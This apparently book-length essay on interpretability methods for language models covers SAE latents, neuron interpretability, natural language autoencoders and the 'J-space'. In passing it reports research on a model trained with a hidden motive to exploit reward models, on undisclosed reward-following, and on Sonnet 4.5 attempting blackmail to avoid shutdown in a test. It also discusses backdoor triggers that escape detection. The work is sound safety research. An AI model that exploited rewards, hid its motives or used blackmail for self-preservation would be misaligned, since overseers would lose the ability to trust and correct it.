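There is no simple correction for this bias, because it sometimes goes the other way. In one type of image network, an object's shape accounted for far more variance than its colour, although shape was harder to learn. Ignoring variance wouldn't help either, since many weak signals are noise. The small network, for example, has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour.

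Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the features that are easiest to detect. Causal tests only partly protect against this, because researchers usually choose what to test with methods that favour high-variance features.

### When the activity hides the computation

Homomorphic encryption is a more extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. To add 3 and 5 in a simple version, the owner of the data adds a random number to each and keeps the last two digits, so 3 becomes 3 + 41 = 44 and 5 becomes 5 + 82 = 87. Someone who knows neither random number can still add the results, 44 + 87 = 131, and pass back the last two digits, 31. The owner then subtracts the last two digits of 41 + 82 = 123 and gets 31 − 23 = 8. If the owner picks new random numbers each time, a probe trained on the encrypted numbers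 would find no trace of the 3, the 5 or the 8. More powerful schemes can carry out any sequence of additions and multiplications on encrypted data.

So a system can use a feature systematically even if no simple method can read it from the system's activity. Homomorphic encryption shows only that this is possible. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push neural networks towards simpler formats.

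### Variance in language models

In GPT-2, variance is a poor guide to importance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that after the model's third block, 2 of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance in the residual stream. Keeping only the directions with the most variance ruined the model's predictions, as measured by perplexity (the model's uncertainty about the next token).

| Directions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
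|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |

The last 0.1% of the variance clearly holds a lot that GPT-2 depends on. The paper's explanation is less convincing, because it defines a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, yet finds that the model is about equally sensitive to all directions. By that formula, the high-variance directions would still be the most important.

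Much of the variance in GPT-2 comes from massive activations, a few values that are far larger than the rest. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value 1,000 and the others are all 1 or −1. An SAE that reproduces the 1,000 and returns 0 for everything else explains more than 99.9% of the variance, but loses all information about the other 99 tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs explain 99.6% of the variance in GPT-2, and argues that massive activations distort this figure. They also distort the results of ablation, the usual test of a latent's importance. Important latents should reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, but they did so reliably only after the highest-variance direction was removed from the SAE's input. The ten most important latents then reappeared at 1.4 to 2.0 times the average rate.

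A low share of variance is equally hard to interpret. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes fifteen latents that respond selectively to names, in a task where the model must work out which person a sentence refers to. Together they explain 30.7% of the variance in the activation at the final token, while the whole SAE explains 99.7%. The rest of the variance may or may not contain more information about names. We also can't infer from the 30.7% how much the fifteen latents contribute to the task, since a feature with 5% of the variance can determine half of a network's answers.

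### Clear labels from models that have learned nothing

Automated interpretability scores measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for models with random weights to test what the scores show.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each one, they made a copy with random numbers in place of all the trained weights, and another that randomized everything except the trained tables for converting tokens to and from numbers. They also included the model as it was before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave every token a new random list of numbers each time it appeared. They trained SAEs on all of these and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion weights then wrote descriptions of the latents and used them to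 judge whether passages had the right tokens marked.

The random models' scores were much closer to the trained models' scores than to the control's. Standard measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar for the random and trained models. In a separate comparison, a very small SAE reconstructed one model's activations clearly worse than the standard SAE did, but its labels scored about as well.

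This is less strange than it sounds, because a random network does not destroy the patterns in its input. If an activation is the sum of two features, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions change, but the strengths z₁ and z₂ stay the same, so an SAE may still find them. A transformer also has steps that don't work like this, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve such structure and may even amplify it. One latent from an untrained model was active on the word "papers" in text about essays, vehicle documents and sandpaper. The latent is easy to describe even though the model had not learned anything about papers.

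The first version of the study concluded that SAEs may give only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. It also noted a difference that the scores missed, which was that latents from random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The later version compared individual latents and attributed more of the problem to averaging the scores. In the random models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse labels. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still fitted their labels well. The later version concluded that only trained transformers produce these more complex features.

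That seems the better reading. The experiment shows that a high score is weak evidence that the model learned a feature. A feature can score high just by being in the data and being preserved in the activations. The experiment doesn't show that labels for a trained model are wrong, or that SAEs find nothing that training put there. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same method on a random model for comparison.

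Another check is to randomize the SAE instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones at isolating concepts such as sentiment in a single latent. They also matched fully trained SAEs on a test that uses latents to edit what the model represents, so a good score on that test doesn't prove an SAE has learned the model's own features.

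### Labels that promise too much

A label comes from passages where the latent is active, so it doesn't show how often the latent fails to activate when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had a language model write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it, so a latent that activates on 2 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 0.2.

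They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 with excellent interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Flaws in the new passages did not cause these low scores. Annotators who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

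About 6% of well-labelled latents is a small share, but the test left out rare latents and those that need a long context. Both kinds may be less reliable. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is that the sparsity penalty discourages overlap, so a latent for mathematics may stay off when a more specific latent for algebra is on.

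Low sensitivity would mislead the hiring model's auditor. Suppose a latent labelled "the applicant is a woman" is active on only two of every ten letters from women. Ablating it can't change the scores of the other eight, so the test would make the model seem to rely on the applicant's sex much less than it does.

A label can also be too narrow. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, whose latents have automatic descriptions. One late-layer latent is labeled "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers steered against this latent and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

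If they had tested the latent only on sentences about drinks, steering would probably have removed the word "coffee" and seemed to confirm the label. They found the mistake by trying an example that the label gave no reason to try. Other labels failed in similar ways:

- A latent for "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals".
- One for exposure to hazards or influential experiences responded to a photographer's exposure settings too.
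- One for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" on its own.

Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. Another coffee latent, in a middle layer, behaved much as its label suggests, even in German and Japanese. The researchers also point out that a failure could come from the latent itself, the automatic description or the steering. In the coffin case, the description seems to be wrong, and "the letters coff" would be a better one. Even with that label, the latent would be of little interest to anyone studying what the model knows about coffee, though it might interest someone studying how the model spells.

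### Latents that look like mistakes

Some latents are active so often that no label seems to fit. Ronge and colleagues found one labeled as being about climate change that was active on almost 97% of tokens. SAE training is supposed to produce latents that are usually off, so many researchers suspected that these dense latents were a flaw in the method. Some changed the training to get rid of them.

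Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They trained an SAE on one of the last layers and removed everything along the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations. Then they trained a new SAE on what was left. If training itself created dense latents, the new SAE should have had about as many as the old one, but it had almost none. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, a new SAE did learn dense latents. The results were similar for SAEs of two sizes, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

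This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses them or that each one represents a single feature. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a dense latent might be a noisy mixture of several rare features.

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which partly explains why they are active so often. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. One latent records the quantity's size when it is positive, and the other does so when it is negative. Between them, the pair may be active on nearly every token.

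Sun and colleagues then looked for the functions of dense latents and found six kinds of latent. The last column of the table gives example questions that each kind might help to answer.

| What the latents track | Evidence | A question they might bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with position | Why does a chatbot write such long paragraphs? |
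| Which of the text's current topics is active | Steering changes the topic of the continuation | Why did a summary of two patients' records mix them up? |
| How widely the model spreads its predictions | Ablating some of them changes the spread | Why is the model so confident in a wrong answer? |
| The first letter of the next word | The words that each latent makes more or less likely | Why does the model fail at writing acrostics? |
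| Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Correlation with part of speech | How does the model tell content words from words like "the"? |
| The direction with the most variance | Alignment with that direction | None known |

No fixed label would fit the latents for the current topic, because what they seem to represent changes from text to text. In one text, a pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs, a language model judged whether the new text fitted examples of one latent or the other. It couldn't decide in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53–80% when they came from other texts. These latents may mark whichever topic is current, though the researchers can't rule out an abstract meaning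 that stays the same across texts.

The latents that affect confidence are easy to miss for a different reason. They lie mostly in directions that the model's final matrix maps to nearly zero, so they do little to make one word more likely than another. But just before that matrix, the model rescales the whole activation, and a large value in one of these directions changes how much the rest of the activation shrinks. When the researchers held the rescaling fixed, ablating the most influential pair of latents had much less effect on the spread of the predictions. Some other latents in the same directions had almost no effect either way.

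More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and most of the analysis covers one model. The unexplained latents include the pair aligned with the direction of greatest variance, so one of the strongest signals in the activations still has no known function.

People who use a model will rarely care in itself about a latent that tracks position in the text, but it could matter to someone auditing a hiring model. Suppose the model gives less weight to the end of a letter, and women's letters tend to mention qualifications later than men's. The position latent would then help explain why women get lower scores, even though its label has nothing to do with sex. To check, the auditor could move the qualifications to the start of each letter and see whether the gap in scores shrinks.

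## How much of what matters can be put into human terms

Some dense latents still have no known function. Better tools may explain them, or they may track something for which people have no concept. We would expect some useful features to be like that, given the philosophical arguments for non-human concepts. Since 2025, researchers have tested how much of what drives a model's behaviour people can put into words, and some of the most hopeful results come from individual neurons.

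### Neurons with one job

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped find some of the early evidence for superposition. In his October 2026 essay, he argues that he and others misread that evidence, and that most neurons have one function that people can describe. If he is right, researchers can study a network directly, without training an SAE first.

The early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In 2019, he and Olah also found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature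 there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames weak tools and a design that made the later layers learn badly. He finds that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks' neurons covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things together.

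Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI studied an older model, GPT-2 XL, and found only about 1.7% of its neurons interpretable, even by the most generous measure. He thinks that most neurons that appear to mix unrelated jobs do so because of the way they grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think its jobs were unrelated.

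Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation a researcher considers. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model could use a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. That test is fairly easy, and good label scores are weak evidence because latents from random networks can get them too. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated neurons and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions.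 This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, so the descriptions captured much of what the rest of the model used from those neurons.

The same paper reports that the model's loss rose by only 2.9% when the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks. They conclude that the strongest activations are the most important and the easiest to describe. They concede that some neurons have several jobs. For example, one that is mainly about Colorado has a rare second job involving tornadoes. A rare job like this could be the one that matters to a safety researcher.

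### Objections to the optimistic case

Newsroom America summarizes several objections that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

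Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone could know what every neuron in a model does and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. Cammarata says it is an open question how much the combinations matter.

Some evidence suggests that the combinations get larger. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has far more neurons. A full explanation of one prediction would therefore have more parts in a larger model, even if each part were easier to describe.

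Clean neurons also wouldn't show how models store features in the residual stream, where researchers usually apply SAEs and probes. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons, because the interference would cause too much noise.

A study of neurons' outputs, rather than their inputs, supports Cammarata's view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the activation for two inputs that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually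 have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

Describing the parts of a model therefore looks much more feasible than it did in 2023. It is less clear whether people can use those descriptions to explain what the model is doing at a given moment.

### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a whole activation in sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a text of a few hundred tokens.

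The method starts with three copies of one language model. The first copy, the target, stays fixed and supplies an activation h. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks for a description of an activation, with h inserted where one token's embedding would normally go. It then writes an explanation. The third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the explanation, without seeing h or the original text, and produces a guess ĥ. Training reduces the average error of the guess:

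training loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer generates explanations and receives a higher reward for those that lead to more accurate reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer and reconstructor on short analyses by another Claude model, which was prompted to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This keeps the explanations readable, but it may also bias them towards Claude's guesses about what a language model thinks. To check whether the explanations carried information in a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points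 and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They measure quality by the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

If activations have an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the guesses have an average squared error of 3, the share of variance explained is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The NLAs scored about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

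### What the explanations found

The explanations were useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model represented the user as a likely Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found cases where someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

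Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, which gave it habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then had to discover the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive, which was more relevant.

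The agents with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time, and the result depended on which layer the NLAs were trained on. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer often included particular biases, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether an explanation described something the model used. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but added a line of code to its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. Because the edit didn't mention any particular number, this is good evidence that the explanation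 had captured what the model took the reward to be. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Invented details and missing features

NLAs also produce false claims about the text. Given a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, one output included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the couplet. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, contained the name of a Korean chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims were more often true when they concerned a text's general themes rather than its details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

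A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but that check doesn't work for claims about what the model was thinking, which are usually what an auditor wants to know. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they then try to confirm by other methods.

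Missing features are harder to notice. A score of 0.6–0.8 means that 20–40% of the variance is absent from the rebuilt activation, and an important feature can account for very little variance. Suppose a hidden trigger adds 10 to one number in the activation at only one token in 10,000. It contributes about 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the variance. If the total variance is 100, an NLA that captured everything except the trigger would score 0.9999, and nobody reading its explanations would learn that the trigger existed.

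Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that the text named every feature, because the reconstructor can fill in whatever usually goes with the things the text mentions. From the words "a formal reference letter", it might rebuild features for politeness and the past tense, although a reader would see neither in the explanation. Some information may also be in a form the verbalizer can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

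### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers looked for the part of a model's activity that the model itself can report. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest continues without being shared in this way.

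The researchers identified the reportable part with the Jacobian lens mentioned earlier. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation at one token changes the final layer's activations at that token and later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J:

J = average of (∂ final activation ÷ ∂ activation at this layer)

word scores = W · J · activation

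W is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. The second formula leaves out a rescaling step. Together, W and J give every token its own direction. As a made-up example, if the direction for "spider" is (2, 0.5) and the direction for "ant" is (0.5, 1), the activation (3, 2) scores 7 for "spider" and 3.5 for "ant". The averaging matters because an activation might lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text, while the lens is meant to pick out words the model is generally disposed to produce.

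The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present at any one time, so 25 active directions do not mean 25 separate ideas.

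The J-space is small but has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to use the concept of a spider without writing the word. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 questions of this type, the researchers used a probe to find a direction for the unwritten concept, then split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped that swap from affecting the J-space.

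### What happens outside the reportable part

Much of what a model does doesn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 various tasks with passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language.

| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
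| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The model clearly used the fact that the passage was in Spanish for all five tasks, but only the first three depended on the reportable version of that fact. In a similar test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same width, and broke its own lines in the right places. The J-space contained no character counts while the model did this. They appeared only when the researchers asked about a line's length or something that depended on it.

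The researchers then removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token. Even in the strongest version of this test, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. It did much worse at translation, summaries and trivia questions, and almost completely failed at two-step reasoning. Its performance on school maths problems dropped far less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in the J-space.

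### Whether reportable means relevant

Reportable features are often relevant to why a model made a deliberate choice. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its suspicion that it was being tested was only part of the explanation.

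But a feature can be reportable without being relevant to what the model is doing. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about as often when the model was continuing the passage as when it was naming the language, but swapping it had no effect on the continuation. So when researchers find a word there, they still have to check whether the model uses it for the task, as they would with a feature found by a probe.

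A feature can also be relevant without being reportable. Sonnet 4.5 can judge sentiment without the J-space, and suppose a hiring model scores cover letters in much the same way. The applicant's sex could then lower the score without "woman" showing up in the lens. If an auditor asked the model about the applicant's sex, the question might bring the word into the J-space, just as asking about line length brought in the numbers, but this wouldn't show how the model had scored the letter when nobody asked. The researchers warn that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour automatically, outside the J-space.

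People can describe some of what lies outside the J-space. A passage's language and a line's width are ordinary human concepts, and the SAE latents outside the J-space are mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, which people can often label. The lens has directions only for concepts that match a single token, so it will miss many that take several words to express. The 10% is an estimate of how much of the activation this lens can read as words the model is ready to say, not of how much people can understand.

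### What a model means by "lack"

When a model describes one of its own concepts, its words may not mean what people expect. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by teaching new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google. They added each word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. The training prompts ended with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and were followed by an answer of the desired kind. One new word stood for single-sentence answers.

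Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model, Gemma, for synonyms of the new word, and its list included "lack". To test this, they put "lack" in place of the new word and asked for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new word, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it signals brevity to models, while "a lack answer" means nothing in particular to people.

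They used the same test on the model's longer descriptions of seven new words. The score is the share of the distance that the wording covers between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

score = (result − usual behaviour) ÷ (training examples − usual behaviour)

The training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" scored (15.8 − 42.9) ÷ (1.2 − 42.9), or about 65%. The table gives results from the main experiment. A score above 100% means the wording had a stronger effect than the examples.

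| What the new word stands for | The new word itself | The model's long description of it | The model's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words they described. The exception in the table was frequent use of "like", a simple habit that a person could describe in a few words. The model had learned the habit well but could not describe it accurately enough to reproduce it. So how well a model explains a feature is a poor guide to whether people could understand it.

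The test also shows only that a description works as an instruction to a model. "Lack" passed fairly well but would still mislead a human reader. An NLA's explanation could mislead people too, if it contains words that mean something different to the reconstructor than to people, although the paraphrasing tests suggest this isn't common.

People already had all seven concepts. Hewitt and colleagues also taught a model a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a property with no everyday name. Examples in the prompt generally failed to convey this property, but people could ask for it with the new word, even without knowing what such answers have in common.

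## How to sort relevant from incidental features in practice

A person can sort a model's features by hand if the question is clear and the list is short. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does this for a classifier that was meant to recognize people's professions but had learned to rely on their gender.

They built a training set from short professional biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The Pythia classifier got the profession right only 61.9% of the time. If we read its "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", it got the gender right 87.4% of the time.

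More data of the original kind would not have exposed the problem, because a classifier that uses only gender makes no mistakes on male professors and female nurses. Marks and colleagues therefore had a person inspect the classifier's features and remove those unrelated to professions. They call this method SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

### Estimating what each latent does

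The first step was to find the SAE latents that affected the classifier's answers. The direct way is to ablate each latent and measure the change:

effect = m(latent set to 0) − m(latent unchanged)

Here m is the classifier's loss, which is −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. A positive effect means that the latent was helping. But this takes a separate run of the model for every latent, so the researchers estimated the effect with an attribution score:

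effect ≈ (0 − a) × ∂m/∂a

The latent's value is a, and the slope ∂m/∂a is how fast the loss changes with that value. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all the latents. If a latent has the value 4 and the slope is −0.3, the estimated effect of removing it is (0 − 4) × (−0.3) = 1.2. This score is zero for any latent that is off, unlike the sensitivity measure in the truth-probe experiment.

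The formula assumes that the slope is constant between the latent's actual value and zero. In the models' early layers its estimates of the effects were often too small, so Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points in that range. They added up each latent's effects across the tokens of a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the latents with the largest effects, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

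Later tests support this kind of estimate. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares predicted effects with the results of real ablations in four language models. Among ablations that had any effect, gradient-based predictions got the direction right 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. The probe scored below chance partly because it predicted no change for latents that were inactive at the last token, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. Gradients also predicted the effects of steering well until the push was several times larger than the latent's highest natural value.

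### Where the person came in

For each selected latent, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most and the words it made more likely, then decided whether it was related to being a professor or a nurse. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. They ablated the irrelevant latents and, in an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

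The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced set. For gender, 50 is ideal because the answers then contain no information about gender. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Treatment | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
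| Ablate random latents | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Classify from a list of named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrain | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Ablate latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Ablate neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
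| Train on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, both classifiers performed about as well as ones trained on balanced data, although their own training data included no female professors or male nurses. Retraining mattered more for Gemma, where ablation alone did worse than the named-concept method, perhaps because the person had left only three of its 46 influential latents in place. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

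The person judging the latents could remove a relevant one, which makes the classifier worse at its job, or miss an irrelevant one, which leaves some of the bias in place. The second mistake is harder to catch because a classifier that still uses gender looks perfect on the biased set. Marks and colleagues had created the bias themselves, so they knew what to look for, and they could check for any that remained using a balanced set. SHIFT is meant for people who don't have a balanced set.

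It is not always obvious whether a feature is relevant or incidental. A latent for caring for sick relatives might be active in nurses' biographies because of their work, or in women's biographies because more of them mention their families. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may differ between annotators and between tasks. The passages that activate a latent most can also suggest the wrong label, as with the "coffee" latent that responded to "coffin".

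Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of a person to rate whether latents were related to a concept. They compared its ratings with their own using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Even after they adjusted the model's instructions, kappa was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model often rated related latents as unrelated.

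*SAEBench* (2025), a later set of tests for SAEs, chooses the latents that contribute most to a probe for gender, so it needs no judge. This is cheaper and works well as a test of SAEs. But it requires texts labelled by gender, so an auditor could use it only for a bias someone already suspected.

### Ruling out coincidences

Attribution requires an output to measure. A researcher who has labelled texts but no such output will usually look for latents that are more active under one label than another. With enough latents, many will differ by chance. If none of an SAE's 32,768 latents were related to sentiment, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still pick out about 1,640 of them.

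Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, dealt with this using knockoffs, a method from statistics. It gives each latent an artificial copy, which has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. Enkhbayar fitted one classifier to the latents and their copies together, then compared the weights:

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

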